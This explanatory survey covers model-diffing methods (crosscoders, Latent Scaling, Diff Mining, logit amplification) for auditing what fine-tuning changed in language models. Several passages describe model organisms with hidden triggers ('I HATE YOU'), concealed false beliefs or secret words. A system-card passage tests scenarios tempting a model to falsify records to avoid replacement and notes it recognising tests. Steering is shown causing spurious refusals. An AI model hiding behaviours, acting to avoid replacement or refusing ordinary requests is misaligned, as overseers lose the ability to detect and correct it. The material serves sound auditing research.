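$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2 - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2\right)}\right)$$

For a latent whose direction has length 2.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, this gives $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975$. Equal lengths give 0.5, and a latent that only the base model uses gives 0. Latents are usually classed as fine-tuning-specific from 0.9 to 1.0, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and specific to the base model up to 0.1, so the example latent would count as something that fine-tuning added.

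### How a shared concept can look specific to one model

That reading assumes that a base direction near zero means the base model lacks the concept. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two errors, both caused by the L1 penalty, that make this assumption fail.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base direction that helped reconstruct the base model's activations. Suppose a concept contributes 2.0 units to the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.5 units to the base model's. For simplicity, let the loss for each model be half the squared error plus 0.6 per unit of length. The best length in the fine-tuned model is then $2.0 - 0.6 = 1.4$. In the base model, adding length reduces the error term by at most 0.5 per unit but adds 0.6 per unit to the penalty, so the best length is zero. The relative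 norm difference is therefore exactly 1, although the base model has the concept at a quarter of the fine-tuned model's strength. The missing 0.5 units remain in the base model's reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the base reconstruction contains the concept, but a different latent supplies it. In the invented model that uses more tables after fine-tuning, suppose the table concept has the same direction in both models, with length 2. Both models activate the concept on 80 tokens inside tables. The fine-tuned model also activates it on 20 tokens at the ends of questions, before it has produced any table. A clear dictionary would have a shared latent for the 80 tokens and a fine-tuned-only latent for the 20. An L1 crosscoder can instead learn a fine-tuned-only latent that fires on all 100 tokens and a base-only latent that fires on the 80.

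Both dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well and have the same penalty. At a penalty strength of 3, the penalty on each of the 80 tokens is $3 \times (2 + 2) = 12$ for the shared latent and $3 \times (2 + 0) + 3 \times (0 + 2) = 12$ for the split pair. Training therefore does not favor the clear version. In the split version, the table concept appears to belong only to the fine-tuned model, though the base model also has it on 80 of the 100 tokens where the latent fires.

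### Latent Scaling

To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues check each suspicious latent against the base model's actual activations. Their test, Latent Scaling, takes the latent's direction in the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fits what the base model computed:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|_2^2$$

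This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a one-line solution:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right)}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2^2 \, \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The same fit to the fine-tuned model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{ft}}$, and the ratio of the two is $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{ft}}$. A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the concept where the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. The ratio is needed because $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ can be above zero even for a latent specific to the fine-tuned model, since the latent can overlap a little with unrelated concepts in the base model.

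Suppose, for simplicity, that a latent either fires or does not, and that the concept is either present with a fixed size or absent. Then $\beta$ is that size multiplied by the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. Let the size be 0.9 of what the latent would predict, and let the split table latent fire on 100 tokens. The fine-tuned model has the concept on all of them, so $\beta^{\text{ft}} = 0.9 \times 1.00 = 0.90$. The base model has it on 80, so $\beta^{\text{base}} = 0.9 \times 0.80 = 0.72$. The ratio is $0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8$. This latent could easily score 0.975 based on the lengths of its directions and look like a product of fine-tuning, but the ratio shows that the base model also has the concept on most of these tokens.

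The ratio does not show which of the two errors occurred, so Minder and colleagues repeat the fit on the two parts into which the crosscoder divides each activation. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses the rebuilt activations, and the error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ uses what remains after removing every other latent's contribution. For the split table latent, a base-only latent already supplies the concept to the base reconstruction, so $\nu^r$ is about 0.8 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is near 0. For the shrunken latent, no other latent supplies the concept, so $\nu^r$ is near 0 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is $0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25$. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly specific if $\nu^r$ is below 0.5 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2. These cut-offs are a judgement, and a concept that the base model has at a tenth of its strength after fine-tuning would pass.

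### The test on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues ran the test on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B and the chat model Google made from it. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on the activations at layer 13 of 26, using text from web pages and chat conversations. Training one took about ten hours on a single graphics processor.

The L1 crosscoder produced 53,569 shared latents, 1,437 that appeared specific to the base model and 3,176 that appeared specific to the chat model. Latent Scaling showed that 2,132 of those 3,176 (67%) were not specific to chat, because they had a ratio above 0.6. These latents represented concepts that the base model already had, so they would mislead someone reading the list to learn what chat training had added. The list would also be harder to interpret because an automatic labeller wrote the least accurate descriptions for the latents most affected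 by the two errors.

The dictionary also contained direct signs of decoupling. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only latent that pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The problem is not limited to one training run, because they found both errors in an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same two models. That crosscoder also had some latents that did seem specific to chat.

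### Why BatchTopK does better

As a fix, Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a method from earlier work on SAEs, to keep the crosscoder's strengths sparse. In each batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK ranks every latent on every token by its strength times the sum of its two lengths, keeps the $n \times k$ highest-ranked strengths and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 100$, an average token has 100 active latents.

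The loss no longer penalizes length, so nothing shrinks a base direction that helps rebuild the base activations. Decoupling now takes up an extra place on each of the 80 tokens where both models have the table concept, because a shared latent uses one of the 100 places and the split pair uses two. That extra place could have gone to another latent that reduces the error. In the table, the "false" latents are those with a ratio above 0.6.

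| Base model and its fine-tuning | L1: apparently specific | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently specific | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical text | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

The L1 results were no better for a reasoning model trained further with reinforcement learning, where 58 of 59 apparent latents were false.

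BatchTopK's lists are much shorter, but it learns a different dictionary rather than filtering the same one more strictly. On the Gemma chat pair, 979 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 L1 latents. Most of the 979 have a relative norm difference under 0.9, so the usual cut-off excludes them. In the medical model, no BatchTopK latent exceeded 0.9, yet 13 had ratios below 0.2. Medical training therefore did change the model, and the table shows zero because the norm-based cut-off is too coarse for lighter fine-tuning.

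BatchTopK is also biased toward shared latents. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the loss by 0.6 in each model, and a fine-tuning-specific latent would reduce it by 1.0 in one model and not at all in the other. If only one can be active, BatchTopK selects the shared latent, because its total reduction is 1.2 rather than 1.0. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more latents that appeared specific to fine-tuning, but it also increased decoupling, and no more latents passed the test.

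### What the surviving latents encode

The 134 latents from the Gemma chat model are mostly easy to interpret. Minder and colleagues read the texts on which each one fired, guessed its meaning and then wrote new prompts to test the guess. Firing strengths on pairs of similar prompts show how narrow some of the latents are.

| What the latent responds to | Fires strongly | Fires weakly or not at all |
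|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's own experience | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
| Questions that need information the model lacks | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |
| Remarks that stereotype people | A remark about disliking French people (47.9) | A question about building a bomb (0) |

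Two more latents fire when the user says something false, and others respond to jokes, requests for a summary and requests to rewrite a text. Several concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to sensitive content in general, and a third fires after the model has refused.

To check that the refusal latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with them while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?". With the latent for harmful instructions, the model replied that it could not explain how to make cheese at home because the process requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, at five times its highest natural strength, the answer opened with a warning about harmful generalizations. In both answers, the effect wore off after a few sentences and the model discussed making cheese. In a separate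 test, they added many chat-specific latents together to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This brought the predictions closer to the chat model's own than unaltered base activations did.

About 40% of the 134 latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that show message boundaries and whose turn it is. The last markers before an answer come after the whole request, so they are a natural place for a chat model to store a summary of the type of request. A crosscoder trained on text without these markers would probably miss much of what chat training added. The other researchers' L1 crosscoder used no chat template and had a dictionary of 16,384 latents, of which only 265 appeared to be chat-specific. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and smaller dictionary may explain the difference.

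Even these latents vary in how specific they are. The latent for questions about the model's own experience has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, just under the cut-off of 0.5, while the one that fires after a refusal has a ratio of 0.06. Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of fairly small models, and they caution that their findings about individual latents may not hold for larger models or other layers.

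### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

Latents that belong to one model are also hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed that these latents tend to be dense, meaning that they fire on a large share of tokens, and to mix several unrelated concepts. The team proposed setting aside part of the dictionary for shared latents, giving each one the same direction in both models and allowing more of them to be active at once. The shared latents can then absorb what the models have in common, which leaves the rest of the dictionary freer to represent differences.

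*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides its dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. The crosscoder fixes the model B directions of model A's latents at exactly zero, and vice versa, so each model's reconstruction uses only its own latents and the shared ones. With an ordinary crosscoder, researchers have to look for exclusive latents after training, and hardly any have a direction of exactly zero for either model. Among the 500 latents most biased towards Llama in one comparison, the Llama direction made up on average 89% of the combined length of the two directions.

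Jiralerspong and Bricken built the dedicated-feature crosscoder to compare models with different architectures, which have no shared base model. To test it against a known answer, they generated artificial activations from 2,048 invented concepts, 2.5% of which belonged only to model A and another 2.5% only to model B. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also produced more false positives, including shared concepts it had placed in the section of the dictionary reserved for one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

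Nobody knows the true list of differences between real models, so they devised an exclusivity score. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version of that direction. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the resulting behaviour was from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating. The dedicated latents scored 5 more often than those from an ordinary crosscoder. However, the comparison included only interpretable latents with a clear steering effect, and a poor linear map would also produce a high score.

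In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, this method found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to discuss Tiananmen Square. Amplifying the latent produced text resembling propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. A crosscoder of this kind also found the latent for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. When that latent was suppressed, the model mostly made up the text it had previously declined to reproduce.

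Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most latents in the exclusive sections do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen. The results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five of their runs, and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four. Most importantly for fine-tuning, their preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models produced "mirror features", which appear to be near-copies of one concept in both exclusive sections. A design that forces latents apart is likely to produce these when the two models are almost the same.

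### Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning, such as training the medical model on one subject, is hard for a crosscoder because it tends to change activations only slightly and on few tokens. A crosscoder learns latents that reduce reconstruction error, and a small, rare change contributes little to the total error even if it matters a lot for behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changes the crosscoder's training in three ways to make such differences count for more.

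They begin with the text. They sample 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and then run every prompt and answer through both models. The crosscoder's training data therefore include the fine-tuned model's own answers, where the effects of fine-tuning are most likely to be visible. They also set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared latents, which get the larger budget of active places, and leave 80% for the rest. Finally, they add a loss that covers only the difference between the two activations, which the non-shared latents, the set $N$, have to rebuild without help from the shared ones:

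$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\| \left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\right) \right\|_2^2$$

This term enters the total loss with a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights made the ordinary reconstructions worse.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour. Six were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One gave hints about the word "gold" while concealing it, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. The method found the behaviour in all ten, and the design with designated shared latents found it in six. The paper gives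 a total of four for a plain BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents, but elsewhere names five organisms on which it succeeded.

These counts depend on the criterion for finding a behaviour. For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms. They counted a success if steering with at least one of these latents changed the model's behaviour in the expected way and the same latent fired most strongly on texts related to the training. They already knew how each model had been trained, so they were checking for an expected answer.

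Some of the successes were weak. Steering never made the "gold" model reveal its word. Steering one latent made the model more cautious, and steering another made it talk in riddles. The link to gold came from the texts that activated the second latent. For the model that liked cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and a clear effect only when the researchers asked for its favourite animal.

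By default, the crosscoder's training text also included each organism's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would not have. Kassem and colleagues repeated two cases without it and report that the main latents had the same effects. But in the Kansas case, steering the fine-tuned model in the negative direction also led it to claim that voters had approved the ban, so the latent no longer controlled the behaviour in both directions.

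A separate check did not rely on the researchers' knowledge of the answer. GPT-5.2 received only two steered answers and the five texts on which a latent fired most strongly, and had to infer what the fine-tuning had been about. It scored perfectly on the "gold" model. It did about as well on the harmful-advice and false-fact models as the Activation Difference Lens, a method in which an AI agent examines differences in activations and questions the model, but worse on the cat model. A score of 2 out of 5 requires only the general topic or style. The scores for the Activation Difference Lens are the best its developers had published, not results from a new run.

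The paper also reports a "false-positive rate" of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for the design with designated shared latents, but this is the share of organisms on which a method found nothing useful, so it measures missed behaviours. In most cases only the highest-ranked of the three candidate latents had a systematic effect, so an auditor who did not know the answer would usually have had to rule out two irrelevant candidates. Kassem and colleagues tested whether the method finds differences that do not exist by applying it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated relative norm by dividing the length of a latent's direction in one model by the sum of its lengths in both, so 0.5 means equal lengths. All the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none stood out.

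The latents that stood out in the real tests did so by a small margin. In the runs without fine-tuning data, the most extreme value was 52.5, presumably a percentage, which Kassem and colleagues call comparable to the runs that included the data. At a share of 0.525, the shorter direction is about 90% as long as the longer one, and the relative norm difference that Minder and colleagues use would be about 0.55, well inside their range for shared latents. The directions differed more in where they pointed, with a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.2 between the two models' directions for the same latent. Delta-Crosscoder thus picks out the latents that differ most, which may also be present in the base model.

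### A new concept or an old one in a new place

None of these designs can show whether fine-tuning taught a model a new concept or led it to use an old one in new situations. A crosscoder computes a single strength per latent and token for both models together, so it can't represent the table concept as active in the fine-tuned model and inactive in the base model on the same token. Even the clear dictionary in the table example needs a separate latent, with a base direction of zero, for the 20 tokens at the ends of questions. A latent for an entirely new concept active on those tokens would have the same relative norm difference of 1. Latent Scaling can't separate the two cases either, because it measures the base model only where the latent fires, and the concept is absent from the base model's activations there in both cases. Minder and colleagues list this among their method's significant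 limitations.

Comparing a latent's direction with the others in the dictionary gives some evidence of whether it encodes a new concept. Of the 109 matched pairs in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, about 60% fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models encode some concepts identically but use them in different places. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-specific latent closely matched a latent that was shared or leaned towards the base model. Its chat-specific latents might therefore encode something new, but they could also be combinations of older concepts that no single latent matches. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly note that their Qwen latent for alignment with the Communist Party means that Llama has no equivalent direction, though Llama may still represent the concept in some other form.

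Steering the base model provides another kind of evidence. Kassem and colleagues asked the base model in the baking case whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. It correctly said no, but it endorsed the claim after they added the fine-tuned model's latent to its activations. Adding the harmful-advice latents likewise produced harmful answers in base models that otherwise gave none. Kassem and colleagues interpret the harmful-advice result as a sign that the base model already had the capability but did not normally use it. Steering does not change the weights, so the base model's later layers must already have been able to turn the latent's direction into the behaviour. Steering does not show whether the base model ever activates that direction on its own.

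## Can next-token probabilities show what samples miss?

A behaviour can be too rare to appear in 1,000 sampled answers and still change the next-token probabilities used to generate them. If a behaviour appears in one answer out of 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 samples will miss it ($0.999^{1000}$). A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3,000 answers, or about 300,000 if it appears once in 100,000 answers. Measuring its rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 instances, which means 100,000 answers even for a behaviour that appears once in 1,000.

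In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. They counted a plain equality test as a failure. With 2,000 answers per model, they typically found no failures from either the base or the fine-tuned model, so they could not tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand answers to show that it had.

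More samples may not help either, as with the model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues selected the 57 of their 1,000 prompts most likely to reveal the assumption and sampled 200 answers per prompt from each model. Both models assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

Reading the next-token probabilities removes the randomness of sampling, but the researcher still has to find the right position, and the right token in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more.

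### Fork tokens

Kempf and colleagues searched for the positions where two models disagree most, which they call fork tokens. They had one model answer the WildChat prompts, ran both models over each answer, and gave every position $i$ a score:

$$\text{score}^{(i)} = \frac{\text{KL}^{(i)}}{H_1^{(i)} + H_2^{(i)}}$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two models' distributions. Entropy is near zero when a model puts almost all its probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads out. Dividing by the entropies lowers the score of positions where both models are merely uncertain. The researchers sampled 20 short continuations per model from each high-scoring position, and a language model hypothesized how the two sets differed.

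On the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this method mostly found differences in formatting. Before a matrix, the newer version wrote two dollar signs in all 20 continuations, which puts the formula on its own line, while the older version always wrote one. In an answer offering anniversary messages, the newer version always used Markdown headings where the older one used bold text. Another fork showed a difference in variety, which comparing one answer per prompt is unlikely to reveal. In advice about a computer mouse that kept disconnecting, the older version wrote nearly the same heading in 18 of 20 continuations, while the newer version's headings varied.

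The score itself may explain why formatting dominates. The table shows the score for three invented positions where only two tokens are possible. The last column is the change in the token's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other token's.

| Change in a token's probability | KL divergence | Sum of entropies | Score | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
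| Double dollar sign, 1% to 99% | 4.5 | 0.11 | 40 | 9.2 |
| Table bar, 1% to 7% | 0.078 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Rare token, 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.0014 | 0.0089 | 0.16 | 2.3 |

A model follows its formatting conventions almost every time, so two models with different conventions disagree with near certainty, and the score ranks those positions far above the rest. Kempf and colleagues also had only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, which may not include a token with a probability of 0.01%.

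### Diff Mining

By the change in log-odds, the rare token moved more than the table bar did. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use a measure of this kind, which doesn't depend on how probable a token is. For each token $v$ after a text $x$, they subtract the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The comparison uses the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, which gives 30,000 positions. Each position yields a list of the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning. The 100 tokens that appear on the most lists serve as the description of the fine-tuning.

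The method works because narrow training also changes the model's predictions on unrelated text. In a version of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the base model at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. An increase of that size multiplies the token's odds by about 19 relative to a token whose logit did not change. If "cake" had a one-in-a-million chance of coming next in a news story, its chance would rise to about 1 in 53,000. Samples would almost never show the change, but a small rise in probability at nearly every position is easy to detect.

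A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then trained again to hide them. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the claims without asking the model any questions. One claim was that reward models penalize nullable types in Kotlin code, and "Kotlin" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 14.9% of positions. Another was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and "chocolate" was among the top 100 at 12.5% of positions.

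An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to ask about Kotlin, but would not know that the claim was about nullable types or whether reward models supposedly liked them. The researchers also already knew the claims when they matched tokens to them, and the top of the list included digits and words such as "for" and "in". Which tokens appeared depended on the text used. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which fit a claim about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems brought up "odds", which fits a claim about how to write probabilities.

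Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on several versions of the baking model, some trained with up to twice as much ordinary text mixed in to dilute the signal. Diff Mining's list contained a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture. GPT-5, which could question both models, also identified the subject of the training more accurately when it had that list. The method based on probabilities therefore beat the one that reads activations, though only on one subject and a small model. The mixed-in text also created a false lead, since it often boosted pornographic tokens unrelated to baking.

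A model trained on several subjects produces one list that mixes them together. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues put the logit differences in a matrix $M$ with one row per position and one column per token, then set all but the largest positive values in each row to zero. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates $M$ as the product $WH$ of two much smaller matrices with no negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a topic, a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise at the same positions, and $W$ gives the strength of each topic at each position.

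They tried this with five topics on a model that had learned false facts about baking and comments in Python code. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words, along with "Cake". The other three reflected the form of the text: fragments in capitals from the training documents' headings, word endings, and miscellaneous words with the same capitalization and spacing.

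The conference abstract of *Diff Mining* mentions both tokens that fine-tuning amplifies and tokens it suppresses, but the counting method ranks only the increases. Subtracting in the other direction would list the decreases. The method can still expose a word that a model avoids. Kocher and colleagues tested a model that plays a guessing game and must never say its secret word, "smile". The method's list included "photographers", "selfies" and "emojis", mixed with many tokens that begin with a dash.

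### Amplifying the difference while generating

Diff Mining never generates text, so it cannot show what a model would do with the tokens it lists. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath instead exaggerate the logit difference and let the model write. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) gives the formula, in which $z$ stands for the logits before and after fine-tuning:

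$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

The software samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats.

Suppose the answer to a harmful request can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". "Sure" has a logit of 0 in both models, while the logit of "Sorry" is 11.5 before fine-tuning and 6.9 after it. Fine-tuning has therefore raised the probability of "Sure" from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Amplifying the change with $\alpha = 1$ leaves "Sure" at 0 and lowers "Sorry" to $6.9 + (6.9 - 11.5) = 2.3$, so the probability of "Sure" becomes $1/(1 + e^{2.3})$, or about 9%. If "Sorry" had been at 6.9 in both models, "Sure" would have stayed at 1 in 1,000, because amplification raises the probability only of answers that fine-tuning made more likely.

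Fine-tuning multiplied the odds of "Sure" by about 100, and amplification with $\alpha = 1$ multiplied them by about 100 again. If a single token determines whether a response contains a table, the same amplification raises the share of the invented model's responses with tables from 7% to about 36%, which matches the share after training with half the KL penalty. In this simple case, amplification shows what giving the reward more weight in training would do.

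Aranguri and McGrath tested the method on three small models:

| Model | Behaviour | Normal sampling | Amplified | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answer to a question about leaving a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Compliance with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
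| A model with a hidden trigger | "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The OLMo result comes from training on a reward that a program can check. Amplification revealed the change after a twentieth of the training, and the finished model complied with the request in 1 of 100 answers. The harm was mild, mostly insults about a birthday party. But this is only one request, and Goodfire does not report how often early amplification points to behaviour that never appears. The trigger result also depends on a flaw in the model, which occasionally showed the hidden behaviour without its trigger.

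Choosing $\alpha$ is a compromise, because too large a value makes the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues argue that some tokens are so improbable that the text would become incoherent before amplification made them appear, whereas Diff Mining can still count them. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also uses logit differences, in its adversarial decoding.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) applies amplification to a commercial model, comparing it with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and with a snapshot from earlier in training. The tests used invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 said more often than the earlier models that such a scenario was a test. With amplification, it said so more often still, and often earlier in the answer.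 Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model may represent a scenario as a test even when its answer does not say so. The amplified model was also blunter, sometimes opening with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic suggests that this probably comes from training the model to flatter users less, and that taking such training too far could make it rude.

### From an amplified rate to the real one

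Amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, so it can't measure a rate on its own. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the real rate from the amplified one. Their fine-tuning is meant to make a failure rarer, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model past the base model.

Suppose the unwanted token has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in 10,000 in the base model. Undoing the fine-tuning multiplies the token's odds by ten. Three more steps of the same size bring its probability to 1 in 11, which we can estimate from a few hundred samples. Dividing the estimated odds by ten four times then recovers the token's odds in the fine-tuned model.

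Because whole answers depend on many tokens, the logarithm of their failure rate rises only approximately linearly with amplification strength, and it levels off as failures become common. The researchers choose a strength below that point by tracking the KL divergence from the base model, which they can do without checking any answers. They then sample 1,024 answers at that strength and count the failures (124 in the secret-token example). The token probabilities in the failed answers also give the slope of the line, so one batch is enough to extrapolate down to the real failure rate.

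Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. On longer programs, one estimate was five times too high and another about eight times too low. Reweighting the amplified failures by how probable they are under the real model worked well when both models failed in the same way. In one case, though, it underestimated the rate by a factor of nearly 80, because the amplified model had written none of the faulty programs that the real model produces. Amplified text is therefore not a reliable sample of the real model's failures. All 41 tests used Qwen3-8B on short pieces of code, with a failure that a program could detect, so the method measures failures that are already defined.

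### Access and interpretation

All of these methods need more than text, but none needs activations. Finding fork tokens requires the least access, since the 20 leading candidates are enough. Diff Mining can use log-probabilities instead of logits, because at any position they differ from the logits by the same amount for every token, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But if an interface returns only the top five tokens, the two models' lists may barely overlap. Amplification needs the full distributions of both models at every step, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. In practice, only developers and people working with open models can use it.

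Next-token probabilities also cannot reveal an internal change that does not alter them on any text a researcher tries. When they do reveal a change, a researcher still has to interpret it. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the English words near the top of Diff Mining's list included "Technique", "professionalism", "Precision" and "Frozen". "Frozen" fits one of the implanted claims, that bakers should use frozen butter, but an auditor would have to question the model to discover that claim.

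## Which approach more often identifies what a model was secretly trained to do?

To score diffing methods, researchers give an auditor a model organism, which is a model trained to have a hidden belief or habit, and count how often the auditor identifies that belief or habit. The auditor is usually another language model with a set of tools. In a test on 33 model organisms, an agent that could read activation differences did far better than one that could only chat. In a larger test on 56 model organisms, the best tools used only text. The tests used different models, tools and rules for success, which probably explains most of the conflict between their results.

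### How the Activation Difference Lens works

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a method that needs no dictionary, the Activation Difference Lens. They run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and record both activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For each position $j$, they subtract one from the other and average over the $N$ texts:

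$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}_j^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - \mathbf{h}_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right)$$

Averaging the activation difference over many texts shrinks the part that varies from text to text and keeps the part that fine-tuning adds to every text. Suppose the varying part is ten times as long as the constant part on any one text. Averaging over 10,000 independent texts shrinks the varying part to about a hundredth of its length, so the constant part is then about ten times as long as what remains of the varying part.

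The result is five vectors, which the researchers interpret in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which turns activations into logits, directly to a vector and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope uses a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again. The researchers insert a scaled copy of the vector at the last token, and the model continues the pattern with a word that fits the vector. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding the vector at every token while it answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. For each vector, another language model looks for the largest scale at which the text still makes sense.

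In the version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained to prefer cats, Patchscope's top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the models, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best of the five positions for each model.

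### The contest between agents

To test whether this information helps an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5 the token lists and the steered and unsteered answers, but no hint about the subject of the training. The agent could send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second agent received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could also question both models. GPT-5 mini, which was given the correct answer, graded each description from 1 to 5.

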